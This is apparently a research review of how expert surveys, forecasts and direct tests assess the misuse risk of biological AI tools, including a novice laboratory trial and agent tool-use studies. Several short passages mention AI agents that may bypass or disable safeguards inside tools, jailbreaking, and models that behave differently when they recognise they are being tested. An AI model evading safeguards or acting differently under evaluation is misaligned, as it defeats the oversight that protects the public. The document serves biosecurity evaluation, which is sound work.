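All of this assumes raters choose the right band. A tool with a capability of 0.5 and an availability of 0.9 is in the most dangerous fifth and should score 6. If raters place its capability one band too low, it scores 3 and the team never tests it in depth. The only way to find out how often that happens is to run some of the tools.

Coarse bands are therefore good enough for a generous first selection, but a team that can test only a few tools needs finer ratings. The simplest improvement is for raters to give a score from 0 to 100 and a range around it on each scale, and for the organisers to assign colours only at the end. The organisers could then select for in-depth testing any tool whose range reaches Red, even if its central score is Amber.

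### Errors that a whole panel can share

Averaging cancels errors only when the experts make different ones. With a new biological AI tool, there may be a single paper to read, and if it is misleading, it will mislead everyone who relies on it. The effect on a panel can be calculated if all the experts are equally accurate:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent experts, and adding more experts with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2.

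Real panels may do better than this. In the pre-2006 studies, very few experts had strongly correlated errors, according to research cited by Cooke and colleagues. But experts in an established field can draw on years of varied experience, and raters of a new tool often can't. The organisers can address this by adding evidence rather than more raters with the same information. They could include somebody who has used the tool, and ask every rater to list the sources behind each rating. Five Red ratings based on the same paragraph would then count as one piece of evidence.

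The choice of panel can determine a survey's result. Organisers tend to invite people they know, who may share their concerns. Righetti recruited subject experts who were easy to reach (convenience sampling), but deliberately included some whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their earlier answers, and Righetti did not know their opinions beforehand. Having an outside body nominate panellists is a good remedy that other surveys could copy. Organisers could also publish each group's results separately, as Righetti did, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on who was invited.

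The panel's mix of skills also matters, since few people know both the tools and the obstacles an attacker would face. Hanea and Nane suggest considering separate panels when a question involves several disciplines, with seed questions suited to each. For a survey of AI tools, one panel could rate the tools' capability and another could judge how much that capability would matter to an attacker.

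Conflicts of interest can push ratings in either direction. Developers would like their own tools to be rated Green and may not mind if a competitor's is rated Red, while an organisation that sells safety tests benefits when many tools are rated Red. Hanea and Nane describe a consent form on which participants disclose conflicts before the elicitation. Disclosure does not remove the bias, so experts should also not rate tools in which they have a stake, though they can still supply facts about them. Seed questions would not reveal this bias, because an expert can answer them honestly and still skew the rating of a tool in which they have a stake.

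Even raters with no stake in a tool usually learn about it from the people who built it. If a paper reports 95% accuracy, raters start from that number and may adjust too little for the favourable conditions of the developer's own test. They can also rate the risk of misuse too low if a paper doesn't mention misuse and they take that as a sign that the tool is harmless.

One remedy is to control what raters see first. A member of staff could summarise each tool's inputs, outputs, training data and test conditions, leaving out the developer's claims about performance. Raters would give an initial range based on the summary, then read the paper and revise it. If the range shifted a lot, the organisers would know that the rating depends on the developer's claims. They could also show raters how similar claims held up when somebody else ran the tools, so that raters had a realistic idea of how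 much to discount new claims.

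## Estimating how fast capabilities are growing

Even a careful rating describes a tool as it was when the experts looked at it. A testing team also needs to estimate how soon the next generation will need testing, because a good test can take months to build. There are four main kinds of evidence for this estimate. Counts of new tools measure how much developers are publishing, and training compute measures how much calculation they use to train a model. Ratings of maturity, such as those Del Castello and Willis collected, reflect how close experts think a technology is to reliable use. Only forecasts of test results concern capability directly, and they are also the easiest to prove wrong.

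### Counting releases

Zakaria charts the growth of the Global Risk Index's eight categories under the heading "All tool categories are growing rapidly". In the October update of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use the index's data to chart the number of biological tools over time. They claim only that, as tools multiply and laboratories become partly automated, the knowledge and skills whose scarcity used to hold back weapons development may spread. A count supports that claim better than it would support one about how powerful the tools are, although a published tool may have hardly any users.

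Part of any such rise can come from the counting method. A running total never falls, because nobody subtracts the tools that users have abandoned. Recent papers are also easier to find than old ones.

More tools don't necessarily mean more capability, either. In Epoch AI's later catalogue, 58 models are adaptations of a single family of protein models. Each counts as a new model, even if it only does slightly better on one task.

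The count can also stay flat while capability rises. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a spring review for NTI, reports that a protein design model released by the University of Washington in December 2025 combined abilities that had previously required several separate models. This model adds one to the count and may make several others redundant. Teran also describes companies that train models on private data and don't release the latest versions. If the best work is increasingly kept private, a count of public tools could level off even as the field speeds up.

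Counts are more useful for estimating the surveyors' workload. Epoch AI's catalogue starts in about September 2024 and includes models from early 2026, so its 1,196 entries average roughly 60 or 70 a month. No panel can rate that many in depth, which is a practical reason for the drastic shortlisting in the Global Risk Index.

### Measuring compute

Villalobos and Atanasov found that the compute and data used to train biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. They conclude only that the pace of the field may be changing, not that capabilities are growing more slowly.

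Epoch AI's later report gives good reasons not to estimate capability growth from compute. Compute does not appear to be the main bottleneck for biological AI, and it may matter even less for misuse. The availability and quality of data seem to matter more. Compute is also hard to estimate because biology models have such varied architectures, and the later catalogue has estimates for only a small subset of them. These estimates span a ten-million-fold range, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so adding or removing a few models could change the apparent trend.

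Less compute has clearly been enough in some cases. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026) describes an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 that came out six months later with comparable capabilities, though its developers used a quarter of the compute. At face value, that means the compute needed halves every three months, but this is only one case, and the later team knew that the approach worked. Teran also cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene expression, though further training might close the gap.

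Pannu and colleagues, like the National Academies, consider the lack of data on what biological sequences do to be a barrier. They add that machines can do a growing share of the laboratory work that produces such data. A large new dataset could therefore bring a jump in capability that no one would have predicted from compute trends.

Not every expert agrees about the bottleneck. One person Teran interviewed thought that "we have all the data points we need" and lack only a smarter system. If that is right, a government that watches for new datasets, as the National Academies propose, will miss the next advance and would need to watch compute or better algorithms instead. Tracking both seems prudent, since recording compute where developers report it takes little effort.

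### Rating the same things twice

One survey can't measure growth, even if it covers tools of different ages. The Global Risk Index covers 57 tools chosen for their potential frontier capabilities, so it would include an older tool only if that tool could still compete. Because the ordinary tools from earlier generations are missing, comparing the scores of old and new tools would make progress look slower than it was.

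Repeating the survey avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute has done so for AI in general through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the summer of 2025, it asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and it asked again nine months later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

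The same people answered the same question, so a change in the panel can't explain the rise. But the rise is in their opinions about 2040, and AI may have advanced more or less than those opinions changed.

Keeping the same raters also makes a small change easier to detect. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the average rating in the two surveys (roughly, how far chance would typically move each average), and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

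standard error of the change = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Suppose each of two surveys has a standard error of 0.3 on a five-point scale. If the second survey uses a new panel, the correlation ρ between the two surveys' errors is 0, and the estimated change has a standard error of 0.42. If it uses the same raters and ρ is 0.8, the standard error of the change falls to 0.19. A true rise of 0.4 would probably be detected with the same raters but probably missed with a new panel.

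The raters' standards can drift, too. Somebody who has just seen an impressive new model may give everything else a lower score. The organisers can check for this by including old tools that have not changed. If those tools averaged 3.0 in the first round and 2.6 in the second, the raters have become stricter by about 0.4, and the organisers could add that to the new tools' scores. This correction works for capability but not for availability, which AI agents can change even if the tool stays the same, so raters would have to score availability with and without an agent's help.

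### NTI's half-yearly scans

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* are the closest thing in biology to a regular expert review. They appear every six months, with input from roughly 10 to 20 experts. NTI invites both new and past participants each time, and a working group comments on the draft.

Teran consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for the first scan, published in March 2026. The predictions for the following 6 to 18 months included better links between AI agents and biological tools, improved protein and genome models, and more automated laboratories. The spring scan covers developments up to the beginning of April. The experts described the period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change, and Teran concluded that progress was continuing largely as expected.

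That conclusion is hard to check. At most about six months had passed since the interviews, so the period the predictions covered had barely begun. The details are also mixed. Protein design had improved and AI coding agents had made computational biology easier, but some experts noticed a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools, and laboratory automation had not brought the transformation some people anticipated. Neither scan uses a numerical scale, so a reader can't tell whether "steady, incremental progress" means faster or slower progress than before.

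The scans do show how quickly a review can become outdated. Two leading general-purpose models came out later in April, and Teran added a supplement under the heading "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". Both models had improved on biological benchmarks, although the most striking advance was in cybersecurity. The main finding about biological tools could still be correct, but anyone who had read only that part would have missed the largest change of the spring.

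### When experts expected a threshold to fall

Forecasts can put dates and probabilities on such changes. In the larger survey that Righetti cites, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Then they estimated it again on the assumption that language models had reached certain capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

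| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a requirement that leading models stay proprietary, and a requirement that DNA synthesis companies screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The generalist forecasters' estimates of the effect of new capabilities were similar to the experts'.

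The two middle rows are odd because the median risk is slightly lower for half of all non-experts succeeding in a laboratory than for a high score on a written test, although the laboratory result sounds far more alarming. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, and the gap may be noise. Still, it suggests that the size of each increase is a rough estimate, and that a testing team shouldn't rank capabilities by such small differences.

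Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute also thinks that models had probably met a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats.

When models reach a threshold within months of a survey, five years or more before the experts predicted, they must already have been close to it when the experts answered, so many experts probably didn't know how well existing systems performed. Organisers can easily fix that part of the problem by running the test on current models first and showing the panel the scores.

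That forecast does not show that the risk is now 1.5%. Later in 2025, the institute asked another panel of 77 people, 30 of them superforecasters, about a similar kind of outbreak. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that this panel's median estimate of the annual risk for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's figure before any assumptions. These forecasters may not have known that models had crossed the threshold, or they may have given it less weight than the first panel did. The panels also had different members, so the comparison is rough. Even so, asking forecasters what the risk would be if AI gained a capability is a poor substitute for asking again once AI has it.

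### Experts underestimate some things and overestimate others

The Forecasting Research Institute has found the same pessimism about AI progress outside biology. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from November and December 2025, in which panellists predicted the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the answer to the 2026 question will be at least 33%, more than twice the median forecast.

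A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes this result look less dramatic. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20% to 33%. The experts were still wrong about the question they had answered, but a test with so few problems exaggerates sudden jumps.

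Another forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. They forecast the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

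Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The medians were about right on two and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, perhaps because respondents had not extended the benchmark's existing trend. Forecasters therefore often underestimate progress, but not by a constant amount that a testing team could correct for.

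Experts have, by contrast, overestimated how well people with access to language models would do in a laboratory. The 77 forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study also predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete all three core tasks. In fact 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

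These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Chance alone could not plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 27%. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. That ranking is tentative because the groups were so small, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who know a task best are the best judges of how beginners will do.

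Test scores can rise before practical results do. A model can improve at written problems as soon as its developers release a new version, but a beginner using it still has to carry out the work by hand, and small mistakes ruin experiments. A survey should therefore ask about test scores and practical results separately. If it asks only when AI will "help" with a task, some experts will answer about test scores and others about laboratory work.

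### How often to survey again

Bengio and colleagues began publishing updates between their yearly reports because important changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks. The Global Risk Index gives a rough idea of how quickly leading biological tools are replaced, since most of its 57 finalists were less than 18 months old. If newer tools displace the leading ones at a steady rate, at least half of any such set will be out of date after 18 months. The table assumes exactly half, and a gap of four months between the end of the search and publication, similar to the delay of NTI's first scan.

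| Time between surveys | Leading tools displaced by the next survey | Average wait for a rating | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 5.5 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 21% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 37% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 24 months | 60% | 16 months | 28 months |

The waits are for a new tool released between two searches. Moving from yearly to half-yearly surveys shortens the average wait by three months. Organisers would save as much time by keeping the yearly survey and cutting production from four months to one, for instance by releasing each rating to testers as soon as the panel has agreed on it.

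A trend takes longer to measure. In the earlier example, a matched panel had a standard error of 0.19. If capabilities grow by 0.4 points a year, the panel can't distinguish the 0.2-point change after six months from noise, but it can distinguish the 0.4-point change after a year. A sensible schedule would be to search for and rate new tools every six months, and to re-rate a fixed set of old tools once a year.

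Some events should bring the panel together sooner. Participants in RAND's governance workshop recommended specific, measurable indicators with "if–then" thresholds, which don't depend on anybody guessing the right year. *From capability uplift to capability governance* gives examples for biology. If AI agents can turn a general biological goal into a series of computing and laboratory steps, evaluators would check whether the agents only suggest ideas or can also order materials and control instruments. If they can do both, the response could include requiring human approval before an agent takes any outside action.

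### Testing before the expected date

A team that plans tests around the median forecast will be late about half the time even if the experts are well calibrated, and the virology result was much worse. The team should work back from the earliest plausible date. Suppose experts see a 10% chance that models will reach a threshold within one year and a 50% chance within four, and the test takes nine months to build. Work should then start within three months, whereas planning around the median would delay it for more than three years.

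Once a test exists, its results are a better guide than the forecast. A simple rule for when to repeat it is:

longest gap between tests = (threshold − latest score) ÷ fastest recent growth per month

If the best model scores 40%, the threshold is 60% and scores have recently risen by up to 4 points a month, the team should test again within five months. Scores can also jump with a single release, as they did on the programming problems, so the team should set the threshold somewhat below the level that worries it and test every major new model. Testing every major new chatbot takes little effort. For biological tools, the team could start with those that did best last time and any that use a new kind of data.

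Laboratory trials need a different schedule because they are slow and the expected growth is small. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters who had seen Active Site's result expected the success rate among people using language models to be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 5% of people still succeeded without a model, a trial of the original size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference in 2030. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 320 people in each group. A large trial every few years, or soon after written tests or harmless laboratory tasks show a sharp improvement, would therefore be more informative than a small one every year.

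## What direct tests show about the surveys' rankings

Direct tests can also check the surveys used to choose which tools to test. If the Global Risk Index ranks tools well, its Red tools should score higher than its Green ones on a test of misuse-relevant capabilities. Three tools from each group could be enough for a first check, because if the ranking were unrelated to those capabilities, the three Red tools would get the top three scores only one time in 20. All six tools would have to do similar work so that the same test could be used for each.

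None of the studies described below made this comparison, though an unpublished or little-known study may have. RAND came closest when it tested whether AI agents could operate two tools from the index's top-priority group. Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners is also relevant because it tested a capability of language models that many experts considered dangerous.

### Agents operating two highly rated tools

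Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, first tested whether agents built on seven leading language models could choose the right tool for a job. They wrote 61 questions around the index's state-of-the-art tools and asked each one both with a list of 53 tools to choose from and without a list. The agents could search the web and had three tries at each version.

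Of these questions, 32 described only a function, such as generating protein structures. With the list, six of the seven agents scored above 80% on these. The other 29 described a project with some potential for harm, and many scores on them were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the difference, but agents that answered nearly every question also did worse on the harm-related questions. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the second may simply have been harder.

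They then gave the agents two tools that the index had marked for immediate attention, one for prediction and one for design. With the prediction tool, an agent had to navigate the code and reproduce results that the researchers had removed from the published paper. It passed if its final figure was within 0.01 of the correct one. For the design tool, the researchers used six checks, three on whether the agent had operated the software properly and three on simple properties of the output. Each agent attempted every version of each task ten times, for about 900 attempts in all.

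Agents that did not refuse usually took a sensible approach and often succeeded, but most were not fully reliable. Many otherwise sound attempts failed because of a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file. One model often abandoned the design task because it wrongly judged the computer too weak to run the software. Lee and colleagues think a user who checked the agent's work could have prevented many of these failures. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, and the agents did worse with it in one version of the design task.

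These results support the index's concern that outsiders could use the two tools, but they don't show that either tool is dangerous. Nobody made the designs in a laboratory, and the researchers deliberately scored the agents' work rather than the quality of the tools' output. They didn't test any lower-rated tools, so agents might operate Green tools just as well. No people attempted the tasks without an agent, so the study can't measure uplift. The agents also started with the software downloaded and its supporting code installed, which removed part of the difficulty that an availability rating is meant to measure.

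The study is not fully independent of the index. Barbara Del Castello worked on both, and Toby Webster and Sana Zakaria, who co-wrote the index, helped review the study. This connection let the researchers use the private version of the index, which includes the tools' names. An outside team would first need access to that version.

### How agents can change the order of the tools

An agent can run a command-line tool for somebody who lacks the skill to use it, but it can't as easily get access to a tool that the developer keeps private. Agents therefore increase the risk from some tools much more than from others, so a ranking that ignores agents may put tools in the wrong order.

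In this invented example, a tool's risk is its capability multiplied by how easily an outsider can use it.

| Invented tool | Capability | Ease of use without an agent | Ease of use with an agent | Risk without an agent | Risk with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public website | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B: free download, command line only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| C: approved customers only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

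Tool A has the highest risk when the tools are used without an agent, but tool B has the highest risk when they are used with one, even though tool B's developer has changed nothing. A team that followed the original ranking and had time for only one test would test the wrong tool.

Even tool C may not stay at the bottom. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its July 2026 brief that agents may become able to imitate a restricted tool with published papers, public data and open-source software, or find another tool that does the same job. The brief also cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a tool. Raters who lower a tool's score because of its safeguards should ask whether those safeguards work against agents as well as people.

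Much of the brief describes what agents may do in the future, based on conversations with experts. It cites Lee and colleagues for its claim that agents can already choose and operate biological tools, so it doesn't add independent evidence on that point.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating agents and tools in combination, but seven agents and the index's 57 tools make 399 combinations, or 11,172 if each agent uses a pair of tools. Testers could use a survey to shorten the list to tools that are freely available but hard to use, since an agent is most likely to change those tools' ratings. They could start with the most capable ones.

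### When the documents mislead the raters

Ratings can also be wrong because the documents give a false impression of what a tool can do. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that filtering hazardous data out of a biological model's training did not reliably remove the capability developers wanted to exclude. A rater who lowered a model's score because of such filtering could therefore rate it too low, even if the model's paper described the filtering accurately.

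Documents can also make a tool look too capable. AlphaFold is excellent at predicting protein structures, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites several studies in which its predicted structures worked less well than experimentally determined ones when used in drug-design software.

To avoid missing a dangerous tool, raters could respond to an untested safeguard by widening the range around the tool's score instead of lowering the score. The top of the range would then still reflect how capable the tool might be if the safeguard failed.

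### What 153 beginners achieved in a laboratory

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were about a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's full results. The trial tested general-purpose language models, so it can't confirm or refute the Red rating of a specialised tool. But it did test a common worry, that models which do well on written biology questions will help untrained people do the practical work.

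The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology project. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no technical help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

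The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

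The main outcome did not differ significantly. Success rates differed significantly only in the last row (P = 0.025). That result is weak evidence because the researchers compared four tasks, and because leaving out people who stopped attending can unbalance randomly assigned groups.

Too few people finished for the main result to show that the models were useless. Given the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

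Afterwards, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined data from all five tasks. They estimated that language models would make a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit would be very surprising. Participants with language models also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the steps are not independent, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones.

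### Where the experts went wrong

The forecasters expected 27% of people with language models and 12% of the internet group to finish. With so few participants, the internet group's 6.6% result is compatible with a true rate of 12%, so the forecasters' clear mistake was about people with language models. They expected the models to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which the trial's results don't rule out. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed even higher rates of 40% for people with language models and 19% for the internet group.

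Experts also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected beginners to struggle with cell culture because people usually learn it by watching someone experienced, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Some later tasks were much harder than expected. Such mistakes would skew the results of any survey that, like Del Castello and Willis's, rates technologies by the steps they make easier.

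A high score on a written test was also a poor guide to practical help. Throughout the trial, participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The experts in that survey thought such a model would raise the risk of an epidemic. They could still be right, because they were considering everyone who might cause one, and trained people may gain more from the model than beginners do.

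Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The groups with and without language models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed the models would have helped.

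The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to find a laboratory or acquire materials, but harder in others, because they had only eight weeks, worked alone and could not study at home. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could enable.

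### The cost of testing people

Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. That is more than 12 years of full-time work for one person, not counting the researchers' time. If the 11 people in Righetti's expert survey each spent the recommended five hours, the survey took 55 hours of their time. The trial took roughly 400 times as much, and nobody could run one like it for each of the index's 57 tools.

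Studies of written plans avoid the cost of a laboratory but still need many people. In January 2024, RAND published a red-team study of 45 participants with varying experience of biology and language models. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the researchers randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and scored each group's plan for a biological attack. Groups with a language model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 participants that year and also found no significant difference.

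A 2023 exercise shows why those comparison groups matter. A few groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so nobody could tell how much of the information the students would have found anyway. Even the better studies were not fully independent of each other, because RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic all worked with the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. If its scoring missed something important, all three results could share the error.

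RAND's 2024 result came from an expensive study but is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models it covered. Lee and colleagues' agent tests should be cheaper to keep current, because they need no human participants and the researchers limited each attempt to four hours. A team could repeat them with each new model and run human studies only when the agents' results had changed markedly.

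### The case for measuring first

Some critics think that governments and researchers should improve their measurements before acting on expert concern. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which first appeared in December 2024, finds that a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test that account are both lacking. Information is only one early requirement for an attack, which also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A study that covers only information can't show how much the overall chance of a successful attack has changed.

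The paper also expresses doubt about biological tools. It predicts uneven progress because suitable training data are expensive to produce and often private. It describes the risk as largely limited to states and other sophisticated users, because the tools are difficult to use well. It recommends studying the whole sequence of steps, concentrating on models built for biology, and basing policy on experiments with clear comparison groups. It also says that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

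Active Site's trial supports the critics' doubts about written tests, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But Lee and colleagues' results weaken the critics' assumption that difficult software will keep unskilled people from using biological tools. There was hardly any experimental evidence on that question in 2024.

In the forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) and an unnamed colleague argue that a catalogue can record a model's size, availability and safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. Without better measurements, governments may rely on size, openness or developers' claims. Size is an especially poor substitute because larger biological models don't consistently do better than smaller ones.

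Aharony wants experiments whose results would change a decision. For example, researchers could test how much of a model's knowledge of one group of organisms carries over to another. If only a little carries over, restricting a small amount of hazardous data might reduce the risk without hindering most research, but the restriction would not help much if the knowledge carries over easily. One such experiment could correct the ratings of many models at once, so it is a better use of money than testing each separately.

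According to the post, a single experiment might show there is no real gap, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or filling it might require a new field. The post also acknowledges that general-purpose AI could replace specialised models, and that some experiments would be too hazardous to run or publish.

Smith and colleagues surveyed experts first because someone has to decide what to measure. The critics are right that a rating is not itself a measurement. Expert concern is enough reason to spend a few weeks testing a tool, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict one that medical researchers use.

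### What tests miss

Better measurement would not remove all the doubt, because tests miss things too. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reviewed the published evaluations of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of the public benchmarks, so those benchmarks were little help in distinguishing a very capable model from an even more capable one.

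Ho and Berg consider a low score fairly good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. The trial results published the following year fit this interpretation.

Companies also published too little for outsiders to judge many of their tests. Anthropic set one threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach it. Publishing the range would have revealed nothing dangerous, though some secrecy is reasonable when a test concerns weapons. Four of the eight companies had published nothing about biological evaluations. These findings describe mid-2025, and practices may have changed since.

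Ho and Berg also note that companies have a reason to test lightly or report too little, since a worrying result could mean extra safeguards and delay. Outside experts who answer a survey are less exposed to that pressure, although they may depend on documents the company wrote. If a company's test and an outside rating disagree, an independent test would make sense.

The evaluations barely covered hands-on skill or access to equipment, which sceptics regard as major obstacles. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but could not rule it out. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions to its new model. They suggest regular, more thorough studies, perhaps every six months, but warn that even laboratory trials could overestimate the danger by supplying equipment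 or underestimate it by ending too soon.

Tests of agents can fail in other ways. In RAND's study, two of the strongest models refused so often that the researchers couldn't properly measure how well these models operated the prediction tool. Refusals are evidence about a model's safeguards, not its ability, and Lee and colleagues warn that a determined user might get round those safeguards. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and nobody knows whether this would raise or lower their scores.

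If a Red tool does badly on a test, the raters may have overestimated it, or the testers may have used it poorly or measured the wrong capability. Testers can ask the raters beforehand which capability worried them and what result would change their minds. They could also ask a biologist who regularly uses the tool to repeat a failed test before anyone lowers the rating.

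## How survey results can divide a testing budget

Even an accurate test wastes money if its result wouldn't change what anyone does. The value of information is how much a team expects a test to improve the decision that follows it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for far more chemicals than anyone has tested, uses this measure to choose between kinds of test. In slides by EPA (2023), the benefit of testing is the expected cost of the best decision without the test minus the expected cost with it. The net benefit is that amount minus the price of the test, and the return on investment is the net benefit divided by the price.

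### What a test is worth

Suppose that leaving a dangerous tool open costs society 100 units. Restricting any tool costs 30, because legitimate researchers lose access, but prevents all of the harm. The probability that the tool is dangerous is p. Without a test, a government can leave the tool open at an expected cost of 100p or restrict it for 30, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. With a perfect test, it will restrict the tool only if the tool is dangerous, at an expected cost of 30p. Therefore:

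value of a perfect test = min(100p, 30) − 30p

| Probability that the tool is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave it open | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 30% | Either | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 90% | Restrict it | 30 | 27 | 3 |

If the test costs 5, only the middle tool is worth testing. The government would leave the first tool open and restrict the third, and a test would seldom change either decision. With these costs, a test is worth doing when the probability is between about 7% and 83%.

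A team with a fixed budget should rank tests by return on investment, which is net benefit divided by cost. Testing the middle tool costs 5 and has a net benefit of 16, so its return is 3.2. A simple test that is worth 5 and costs 1 has a net benefit of 4, so its return is 4. Five such tests would bring a net benefit of 20 for the same money.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed harm. If the harm from leaving a dangerous tool open were 1,000 instead of 100, testing the tool at 5% would be worth 28.5, more than testing either of the others. Righetti's participants gave a roughly thousandfold range for expected deaths, so nobody can claim to know the right figure. A team can still write down its assumed figure and check whether a different one would change its choice of tests.

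### Safeguards for some tools and tests for others

In this example, the highest-rated tools need safeguards immediately, and the uncertain ones need testing. This fits RAND's view that the Global Risk Index's Amber tools warrant case-by-case follow-up. It fits less well with the recommendation on Zakaria's slides to "urgently assess priority tools in greater depth".

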